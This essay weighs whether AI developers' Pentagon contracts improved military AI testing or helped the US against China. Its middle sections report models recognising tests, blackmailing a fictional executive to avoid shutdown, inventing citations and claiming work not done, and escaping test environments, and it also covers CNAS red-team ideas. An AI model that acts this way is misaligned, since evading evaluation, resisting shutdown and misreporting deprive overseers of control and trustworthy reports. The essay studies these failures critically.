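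The Pentagon says it is happy with the change. Michael told reporters that officers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He is a party to the dispute and gave no test results, and officers' preference for a model is weak evidence of how often it misidentifies a target. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where staff could not build their own agents or use AI in their inboxes, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models.

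Michael also said that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and that it now wants several. Using several makes sense for the military whatever one thinks of Anthropic, but it also means that the next developer to object will be easier to replace.

A developer may be in a stronger position if its technology is hard to replace. In April, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work and gave government partners access. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model. If those reports are right, one part of the department was adopting Anthropic's newest technology while the rest was removing Claude. The Pentagon could find other models for ordinary analysis, but it apparently didn't want to wait for another that could do the most advanced cyber work.

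### What the refusal changed

A pessimist would say that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits only while it had no strong reason to object. Once it insisted on "any lawful use", Anthropic kept the limits in its own contracts, but the Pentagon moved the work to companies with looser terms. On this reading, a developer can influence the military only in ways that the military doesn't mind.

An optimist would point to what followed the refusal. On March 2, three days after the designation, OpenAI announced the additional wording on surveillance, including the mention of commercially acquired data. Later that month, Democratic senators began drafting and introducing limits on the same two uses Anthropic had refused to allow. If the refusal caused these changes, Anthropic may have done more for its red lines by leaving than it could have by staying.

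OpenAI's change came after Anthropic's refusal, but that doesn't prove the refusal caused it. The more direct cause was the backlash against OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic". But people were angry partly because OpenAI had signed only hours after the government punished Anthropic for holding limits that Altman said he shared. The new wording also addressed government purchases of Americans' personal data, the example Amodei had used in his statement of February 26. OpenAI probably would not have asked for that wording, at least not so soon, if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

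Hegseth and Trump probably deserve as much credit as Amodei for the public attention to Anthropic's refusal. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and hired someone else, which even Judge Lin said it was entitled to do. A supplier losing one contract over two clauses would have been a small story in the trade press. Instead, the government designated Anthropic a security risk, which it had never done to an American company, and this turned the dispute into a national argument. The next developer to refuse can't count on the same publicity, since officials may have learned to be quieter.

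The refusal and the backlash did not set a new minimum for Pentagon contracts. The improvement was limited to a clause in OpenAI's contract, and lawyers doubt its wording. Less than two months later, in April, the Pentagon signed a major contract with Google that lacked the clause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement appeared "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and that Google's did not.

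It is also uncertain whether the refusal prompted the senators' bills. The senators chose the same two issues as Anthropic, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But people were already debating those issues before the talks collapsed, and Alan Rozenshtein had called for legislation on February 20. Drafts or statements from the senators' offices could show that they acted because of the dispute. Even if they did, the refusal would so far have led only to bills that have not become law.

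Anthropic's refusal may also have made other developers less willing to refuse. Nolan notes that Google can now argue that rejecting the Pentagon's terms carries serious legal and business risks. The lost contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Kahn reported that Anthropic expected revenue of at least $18 billion in 2026 alone. The designation was the bigger deterrent, because Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller developer might not survive such losses. If the September ruling stands, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms could lose the sale and also be barred from supplying the Pentagon's other contractors, as Anthropic was. It would risk little more than the sale if the full appeals court overturns the ruling.

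## Has military testing improved since the developers arrived?

OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept their contracts. If careful suppliers make military AI safer by taking part, the Pentagon should now be checking its AI better than it did before they arrived.

Anthropic's partnership with Palantir began in November 2024, and all four developers had contracts by July 2025. The fairest baseline is therefore how the Pentagon was testing AI at the end of 2024.

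### The starting point

The Pentagon adopted its AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared. In May 2021 it built them into an approach it calls Responsible AI and set up a working council to coordinate it. In 2022 it issued a plan with 64 lines of effort, meant to give officials the tools and procedures to apply the principles at every stage of an AI system's life. This history comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

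The Pentagon always pursued responsible AI partly to speed up adoption, because it expected people to adopt AI faster if they trusted it. This is a sensible plan as long as the trust comes from good tests.

The Pentagon didn't have good tests for language models. In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima to review generative AI. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists the weaknesses the task force found: models made things up, nobody could explain their answers, they had security vulnerabilities, and the techniques for testing them were limited. The task force wanted leaders to use generative AI only for suitable jobs, and users to understand its limits before relying on it where safety was at stake.

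The task force recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects and giving users plain-language guidance. It gave the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, the job of finding better testing methods, with help from the operational test office. But it also asked for more pilots and quicker security approvals, and it advised the Pentagon to rely on commercial models wherever they were good enough.

By the Pentagon's own account, its testing was weak when the developers arrived, so almost any published test of a frontier model on a military task would have been progress.

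### Pilots without published results

On December 11, 2024, the Pentagon closed Task Force Lima and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had $100 million in initial funding, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals. Radha Plumb, who then ran CDAO, said the cell would carry out the task force's recommendations. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* describes the cell's purpose as speeding up and expanding the use of AI tools, including frontier models. DefenseScoop reported that the task force had sorted possible uses into 15 areas, from command and control to healthcare management, and that the cell was to test technology through rapid experimentation and prototyping.

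Officials can learn from a pilot whether staff like a tool and how much time it saves. To learn how often the tool makes a dangerous mistake, they need someone to compare its answers with known correct ones. The embedded test teams could have done that, but no error rate from the cell's pilots appears to be public.

Plumb made her announcement under President Biden, about six weeks before Donald Trump took office, so the push for speed began before Hegseth arrived at the Pentagon and before the July 2025 contracts.

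### The test office loses most of its staff

The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of scandals, including one over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) put the office's senior executives on leave, ended its contractor support, and gave it seven days to send layoff notices. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

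Cutting the testing office's staff to 30 was a reduction of between 63% and 76%, depending on the starting count. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94 before the cut, including 82 civilians. GAO later counted 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

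The number of weapon programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 to 173, according to a critical letter members of Congress sent to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). But the number of programmes per authorized civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. For about two months they had trouble getting test data because the Pentagon had stopped the contract of the organization that managed it. But GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes. Two new units, for cyber and space, filled their posts faster than most of the office, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s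 push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

GAO was studying weapon programmes in general, not AI, and the staff who warned of hidden faults stand to gain from a bigger office. But Task Force Lima had asked the testing office to help develop tests for generative AI, and less than six months later Hegseth removed most of the staff who might have done that work. The public can also see less of the office's remaining work. Its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026, according to the letter to Hegseth.

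### Responsible AI without a council

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts from the GAO audit that the Responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. The Pentagon signed its contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI during that gap. CDAO officials told GAO they had had other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. Officials elsewhere in the department said they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others were doing the work while it built its own oversight system.

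The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter. Only three of CDAO's ten Responsible AI posts were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO has also moved down the hierarchy. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, instead of the deputy secretary of defense. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staffing problem.

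GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, officials said that none of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to give a rate for the whole department, which reported 378 AI uses in February 2026. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would fit a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But the survey does show that a system can get through the Pentagon's procedures without requirements based on the Pentagon's own tenets. GAO had no comparable survey from 2024, so the results don't show whether this has become more common.

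### A million users before an assessment

While these offices shrank, commercial models spread through the department. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

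The Pentagon announced that all three models had cleared Impact Level 5, its highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The authorization means that the cloud service protects the data well enough, but it doesn't measure whether the model summarizes a document correctly.

Most of the work on GenAI.mil is mundane. The Pentagon suggests using ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a wrong answer about a travel form is not dangerous. But small error rates add up at this scale. If each of 1.7 million users asked one question a week and the models got 1% of the answers wrong, staff would receive 17,000 wrong answers every week, and how many of those mattered would depend on how well people checked them.

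Some managers are pressing staff to use the models. One official told Vincent that team members must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn. People do learn a tool's limits by using it, and CDAO staff also give training, such as a July session that taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. Task Force Lima had asked for better training, so this is some improvement. The Pentagon could measure whether trained users catch more errors, but it has published no such figures.

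### A new duty to assess models

The clearest improvement since 2024 is Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, which took effect on December 18, 2025. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and then to assess all its "major" AI systems. The text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built the models, and compliance with ethical principles. The team that writes it must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, which is close to what safety engineers such as Khlaaf and Myers West have asked for.

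The timetable is slow. The Pentagon had until June 1, 2026 to set up the team, and there seems to be no public record of whether it did. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments by January 1, 2028, when GenAI.mil will have been in use for two years. By contrast, Hegseth called in a January 2026 memo for new models to enter military use within 30 days of public release.

The law also has gaps. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a specialized targeting tool with 400 users would be exempt from the mandatory assessment, even if its mistakes could kill people. The law requires seats on the team for information officers, AI officers and acquisition executives, but not for the operational test office, though the defense secretary may add it.

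The same act also requires intelligence agencies to set testing standards based on risk and tightens congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. For the 2027 act, a House Armed Services Committee draft proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would give the Pentagon a way to collect cases like the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The draft also includes a framework for deploying models rapidly.

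These requirements call for testing, but the Pentagon has not published a test report, a military benchmark or an error rate for any of the frontier models it bought in 2025. It may have classified results, and some secrecy is justified because an enemy could exploit a list of a model's weaknesses. But it could release a summary of what it tested and whether the model passed.

### What the developers agreed to teach

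According to contract files released in September 2026, the companies were to advise the Pentagon through risk forecasts, tabletop exercises, comments on its strategy and, in Google's case, seminars on responsible AI. The Intercept reports that they also agreed to brief officials on how their models perform, give case studies of how people use them, and predict where the technology is going, and that Google would describe how adversaries use AI.

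The item most relevant to safety is "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". According to the contracts, developers know what their next models will be able to do, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. This is a good reason to consult them, because only the developer can examine a model that is still in training, before it reaches military testers.

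In March 2026 the Pentagon also said it would convene a working group of AI developers, which could have become a permanent source of this advice. No membership list, minutes or recommendations from the group appear to be public.

The same is true of everything the companies promised in 2025. No forecast, exercise report or Google seminar outline is public, and officials have not publicly traced any Pentagon rule to the companies' work. Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions. Much of this material would be secret even if it were excellent, so its absence doesn't show that the companies failed to deliver. But without it, the public has to take on trust any claim that this advice is a benefit of taking part.

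Khlaaf doubts the advice is any good. She told The Intercept that the developers have offered little evidence for their risk forecasts and have focused on dangers that suit them, such as an arms race. She also sees a conflict of interest when a company judges the risks of a product it sells. The conflict is real, but the Pentagon could limit it by asking for forecasts it can check. If OpenAI predicts that its next model will cite a nonexistent source in fewer than 2% of intelligence summaries, testers can count the summaries that do. A developer that is often wrong, or always wrong in its own favour, would soon lose credibility.

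### Models that recognize a test

Much of what outsiders know about how frontier models fail comes from research by the developers. *Off Target*, a working paper published on March 24, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviews this research and what it means for the military. It includes no original experiments.

The paper distinguishes unreliable models, which make mistakes in pursuing their operators' aims, from misaligned models, which have learned a different aim that may produce the same behaviour until conditions change. CNAS describes a game-playing agent that seemed to have learned to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the course. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went right.

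The Pentagon built its testing methods around ordinary software. When a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers, engineers could trace the error in the code. They can't read a neural network the same way, so they have to infer what it will do from how it behaves in tests.

Tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more.

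Testers could greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it can recognize tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 80% of tests. It would then misbehave in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognize, or 1% of all tests. A team that ran 300 trials would see three failures on average, instead of the 15 expected at the real rate. More trials of the same kind would estimate the 1% rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal the 5% rate.

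Other experiments in the review tested models under pressure. In June 2025 Anthropic put leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send emails. When a model received information that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, it often resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenario contrived, and CNAS accepts that models have behaved worse in experiments than in real use so far. OpenAI found that in conversations typical of real use, GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not done, even though its written reasoning contradicted these claims. An intelligence analyst would need to know how often a model does this.

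None of these experiments gives a failure rate for a military job. CNAS found only limited research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave, but suggests that they might, because war is full of deception and situations that were not in a model's training. The experiments also used models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4) that their developers have since replaced. CNAS notes that some later models were both more capable and better behaved. But it also reports that the training behind recent progress tends to make models more likely to recognize tests, so newer models are not necessarily easier to test.

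CNAS wants the government to build up testing that "does not rely solely on developer claims". One of its proposals is to give a red team the access that a misaligned model would have, such as an email account and a code repository, and see whether the team can do damage without setting off the safeguards. If it could, the safeguards would need work, whether or not the model was actually misaligned. CNAS also advises agencies to buy from at least two developers, so that they can use one company's model to check another's. The Pentagon has done that since it broke with Anthropic, though Michael's stated reason was to keep up with whichever model was best.

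The review offers some support for the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI found many of these problems in their own products and published their findings, and CNAS argues that a buyer needs to know how a developer trained a model. But because those findings were public, the Pentagon could have learned from them without signing a contract with either company.

### Models that left their test environments

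The break-ins at other companies during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests became public in the summer of 2026. CBS News called one incident that Anthropic disclosed the fourth of its kind.

Critics saw this as a reason not to let the developers advise the military on safety. Khlaaf questioned whether companies that could not contain their own models were fit to help build guardrails for anyone else. Vivian Dong, of the legal group that helped The Intercept obtain the contracts, pointed out that the same technology was informing the Pentagon's decisions. The developers' defenders can answer that nobody else has run as many such tests, and that the Pentagon is better off learning about these failures from a company's report than from an attack on its own network. Both sides have a point, since the developers found the dangerous behaviour but failed to contain it.

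In early August the White House invited AI companies to review a new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes the measures under discussion as secret and says that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" while the companies offered ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. The White House completed the voluntary framework that month. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the administration had not published it.

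A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text of a secret AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the large companies had seen it, while developers of open-source models were mostly left out. This is the most visible case of developers helping to shape government testing of AI, but outsiders can't judge whether the developers made the testing stricter or looser. It is also unclear whether the framework applies to the Pentagon.

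Civilian testing could still affect the military, because Section 1533 lets the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments to meet its own requirements. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is an obvious source. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If the Pentagon relies on the centre's tests instead of running its own, any political pressure on the centre would also affect military decisions.

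### Did the developers cause any of this?

The Pentagon's capacity to test weapons has got worse since 2024, and its Responsible AI programme went months without a working council. The legal requirements for testing AI models have improved, but the Pentagon hasn't published its tests, so whether they have improved too is unknown.

There is little sign that the developers caused the decline. The council stopped meeting more than six months before the July 2025 contracts, and Hegseth cut the test office in May. He said the cuts would reduce bureaucracy, and the Pentagon later told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had been involved in the review. Members of Congress have asked whether defence companies helped choose which programmes the test office would stop overseeing, but they didn't ask about AI companies in particular.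 Any answer from the Pentagon isn't public.

There is also little sign that the developers caused the improvement. Congress wrote Section 1533, and nothing in the text attributes it to a supplier's advice. If a developer lobbied for the section, or persuaded a committee to include it through briefings, it could strengthen the participation argument considerably by releasing the correspondence.

The developers' one clear effect was to give the Pentagon far more AI to test. GenAI.mil could not have reached 1.7 million users without Google's model. If Google had refused, another company would probably have supplied one, so this isn't a strong reason to blame Google in particular. But a careful supplier that knew about the cuts could have made its help with testing a condition of the sale, and no published term shows that any developer did.

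Defenders of taking part can still argue that things would have been worse without the developers, whose engineers may have talked officials out of a reckless use that nobody outside will ever hear about. The Pentagon could find out whether this happens. OpenAI's contract lets its engineers work at military headquarters, so GAO could check whether headquarters with these engineers find more errors and postpone more uses than those without them. The comparison would be fair only if the Pentagon chose the locations at random, because a headquarters that asks for outside engineers probably already takes testing seriously.

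## Does staying ahead of China depend on it?

The developers' argument about China could be sound even if they had done nothing for military testing. It rests on four claims: that China's military is adopting advanced AI, that a lead in models becomes a military advantage, that the Pentagon needs safety-focused developers to get that advantage, and that a lead lets democracies set norms for everyone. There is plenty of evidence that China's military wants AI, but much less that the United States would fall behind if one careful developer stayed out of military work.

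### What China's military is asking for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media, tools to match intelligence to target locations, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across 200 miles. Many requests seemed aimed at American strengths, such as ships, submarines and satellites. The PLA also wants decision-support software partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement.

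Many of the newer requests involve language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a unit that in August 2025 wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools in about six months of 2025. A Reuters review carried by BusinessWorld found DeepSeek in a dozen tenders, but Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

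The PLA may also deal directly with developers. People linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI company Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026, according to a congressional report summarized in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

Probasco and colleagues could not tell from the requests for bids whether the PLA had adopted any of the products or how well they performed. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. Recorded Future goes a little further in *Artificial Eyes*, judging that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. The PLA is clearly trying to use these models, but there are no public error rates for its systems or the Pentagon's.

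### How large is the American lead?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best public American models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a closed model had matched its score on a general index. On December 3, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind when it came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag for open models in general at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

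These figures compare only public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best AI systems each government could obtain may be larger or smaller than the gap between public models.

The gap has been wider in cyber operations. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported British and American government tests of Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, including its ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

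That result was soon out of date. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee cite this report, and their Republican chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how researchers at Epoch AI then had Zhipu's GLM-5.3 break into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

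Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed models on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), which is close to the chairmen's five months. The chairmen's stronger point is that a six-month lead may not be enough for safety, because a model that far behind the best can now do serious damage.

Some of the American lead also leaks to China. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a PLA cyber-warfare unit that normally could not put classified code into a foreign model. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military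 networks. Researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media. Both were ordinary commercial models, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not have prevented this by either selling to the Pentagon or refusing to.

### From a better model to a stronger force

A lead in AI models helps a military only once its staff have the models and use them well. Probasco and colleagues warn that the US military could fall behind the PLA in deploying AI even if American companies have the most advanced models.

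The delay in fielding a model can easily be longer than the lead. If each military starts with the best model it can get, then on the day that model enters service, it trails the best American model by the original gap plus the time the military took to install it. The table uses Raschka's gap of about three months for China, the PLA's typical deadlines, and, for the Pentagon, both Hegseth's 30-day target and the roughly seven months it took to move classified work off Claude.

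| Military | Gap at the start | Time to field | Distance behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, at Hegseth's target | 0 | 1 month | 1 month |
| United States, at the pace of replacing Claude | 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| China, with a three-month project | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| China, with a six-month project | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

This is only an illustration, because the Pentagon moved Maven months before it finished the rest, and some of the PLA's short projects may have produced nothing useful. But if the Pentagon takes seven months and the PLA takes three, the American lead in models is gone by the time soldiers use them. That is a good argument for Hegseth's impatience with slow procurement, though the comparison doesn't measure how often either side's model is wrong.

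### What the Pentagon loses without one developer

If the US needed Anthropic in particular to stay ahead of China, excluding the company should have visibly hurt the Pentagon. Hegseth seems to have expected a loss, since he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its product and would have had little reason to do so if it were easy to replace.

The loss since then has been modest. Maven now runs on other developers' models, which the Pentagon says its officers prefer. The clearest losses were the months of work spent switching models and access to Anthropic's newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on Raschka's index in December. In cyber operations, where a few months' lead may matter most, the National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos anyway.

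If every leading developer refused, the Pentagon would be at a serious disadvantage. The best open-weight American model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places 177 days behind the best closed model. If the Pentagon could have used only open-weight American models, it would have been about three months behind the best model that the PLA could download. This supports the view that some capable American company should supply the military. It doesn't show that the company has to be a careful one, and xAI has given no sign of refusing.

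Defenders of the participation argument say that refusing achieves nothing because another company will supply the military, but also that democracies could fall behind if careful companies refuse. Both can be true of the same refusal only if the replacement company's AI is considerably worse. In 2026 the replacements seem to have been nearly as good, so refusing did little to stop the Pentagon or to help China.

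The American lead over China depends more on computing power, chip controls and commercial models than on safety-focused developers' military work. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. McFaul and Bresnick argue that restricting chips slows the PLA because China's commercial labs build the models it uses. They found that a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025, although American rules forbid exporting them to China. Anthropic can support chip controls and train leading models for commercial customers with or without a Pentagon contract.

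CNAS expects that trust, rather than ability, will increasingly limit what armed forces can do with AI, so safety-focused developers may have something particular to offer in future. A commander gets more from a planning model connected to command systems than from one that works alone, but only if the commander can rely on it to pursue the intended aim. A developer that could prove its models reliable in this way would give its customer an advantage over the PLA. No developer has published such a proof for a military use. CNAS cites the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a reminder that disagreements about a model's reliability can delay adoption.

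### Who sets the rules?

The hope that democracies will set norms for military AI predates the developers' contracts. In February 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It calls on states to give each system a well-defined use, test it rigorously, train the people who use it, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not, and it is not legally binding.

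The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI. The United States and China both joined the call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, Reuters reported, and the United States and China both declined.

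On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

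American support for strict norms has shrunk, when it should have grown if a lead in AI, together with careful suppliers, led a government to promote them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had Pentagon contracts when the United States declined to sign in A Coruña. The most likely cause of the drop in support is the change of president in 2025, which had nothing to do with the developers. But there appears to be no public record of any developer persuading American negotiators to take a stricter position, at the summits or in Geneva. A company's submission that later appeared in an American proposal would be good evidence of such influence.

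A lead could still help a government that wanted strict rules. Allies that buy American systems may copy American procedures, and a country that is ahead has more to offer in a negotiation. But the leader's conduct also sets norms. A military that shows it can hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, but publishes no error rates, teaches others to value speed. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the race undermines its own justification, because a country that lets technologists decide what risks the public must bear adopts the habits of the autocracies it wants to beat.

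### Does racing make both sides careless?

People who oppose racing argue that each side rushes in response to the other. In their account, American officials see China experimenting quickly and shorten their own tests, and Chinese officials respond by shortening theirs. Neither side gains much of a lead, and both end up with less reliable systems.

Parts of this cycle are visible. Probasco and colleagues cite the PLA's short deadlines as a further reason for the Pentagon to reform its own procurement, and the PLA's requests show that it is trying to offset American advantages. Probasco and colleagues want the United States to adopt AI responsibly, but concern about falling behind can also weaken testing, as Hegseth's memo shows by ranking the risk of delay above the risk of imperfect alignment. The PLA's requests show that the race with China, which Khlaaf and Myers West call "purported",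 is more than the developers' invention, but the requests don't show that the less careful side will win.

Carelessness on both sides could be especially dangerous in a crisis. The PLA wants systems that predict political events from large amounts of public data. Probasco and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders come to rely on these systems, they might not understand an American signal meant to calm a dispute. The Americans have the same weakness, as their false AI-generated report about a Chinese ship showed. If each side had a system that was slightly too likely to report a threat, each could react to the other's reaction before anyone checked the original report.

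Advocates of racing reply that restraint by one side gives the other no reason to follow. If the Pentagon spent an extra six months testing a targeting system, the PLA could use the time to catch up. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the A Coruña summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each does better by ignoring the limits, although all would do better if everyone kept them.

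The reply is a strong argument against giving up a useful weapon without an agreement, and it is also an argument for negotiating one. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which shows that the two governments can state a common limit when both see a benefit. Probasco and colleagues think that binding agreements on decision-support systems are unlikely but that talks could eventually produce shared norms.

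The reply is much weaker against one company's refusal. Anthropic's decision to keep two limits did not restrain the United States, because the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

### When weak testing is a military disadvantage

The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that a country gains by fielding a system without testing it first. Khlaaf and Myers West dispute this. They argue that faults in AI systems lead to tactical and strategic mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit, and that lowering the standard could therefore itself put the United States behind China.

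The table shows why this matters, using invented scores for the United States, where higher is better. China faces the same choices.

| What the United States does | If China tests first | If China fields at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 3 | 1 |
| Fields at once, and faults cost it nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Fields at once, and faults cost it 2 points | 2 | 0 |

If faults don't lower its score, the United States does better by fielding AI systems at once, whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both get 2 points when they could have had 3 by testing first. But if faults lower the United States' score by more than 1 point, it does better by testing first whatever China does, so the Pentagon doesn't need China to test too.

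Past failures suggest that faults can do serious harm. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied aircrew. CNAS notes that incidents like these drove decades of investment in testing. CNAS also explains that a more capable model can make matters worse, because a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find more of them as it improves.

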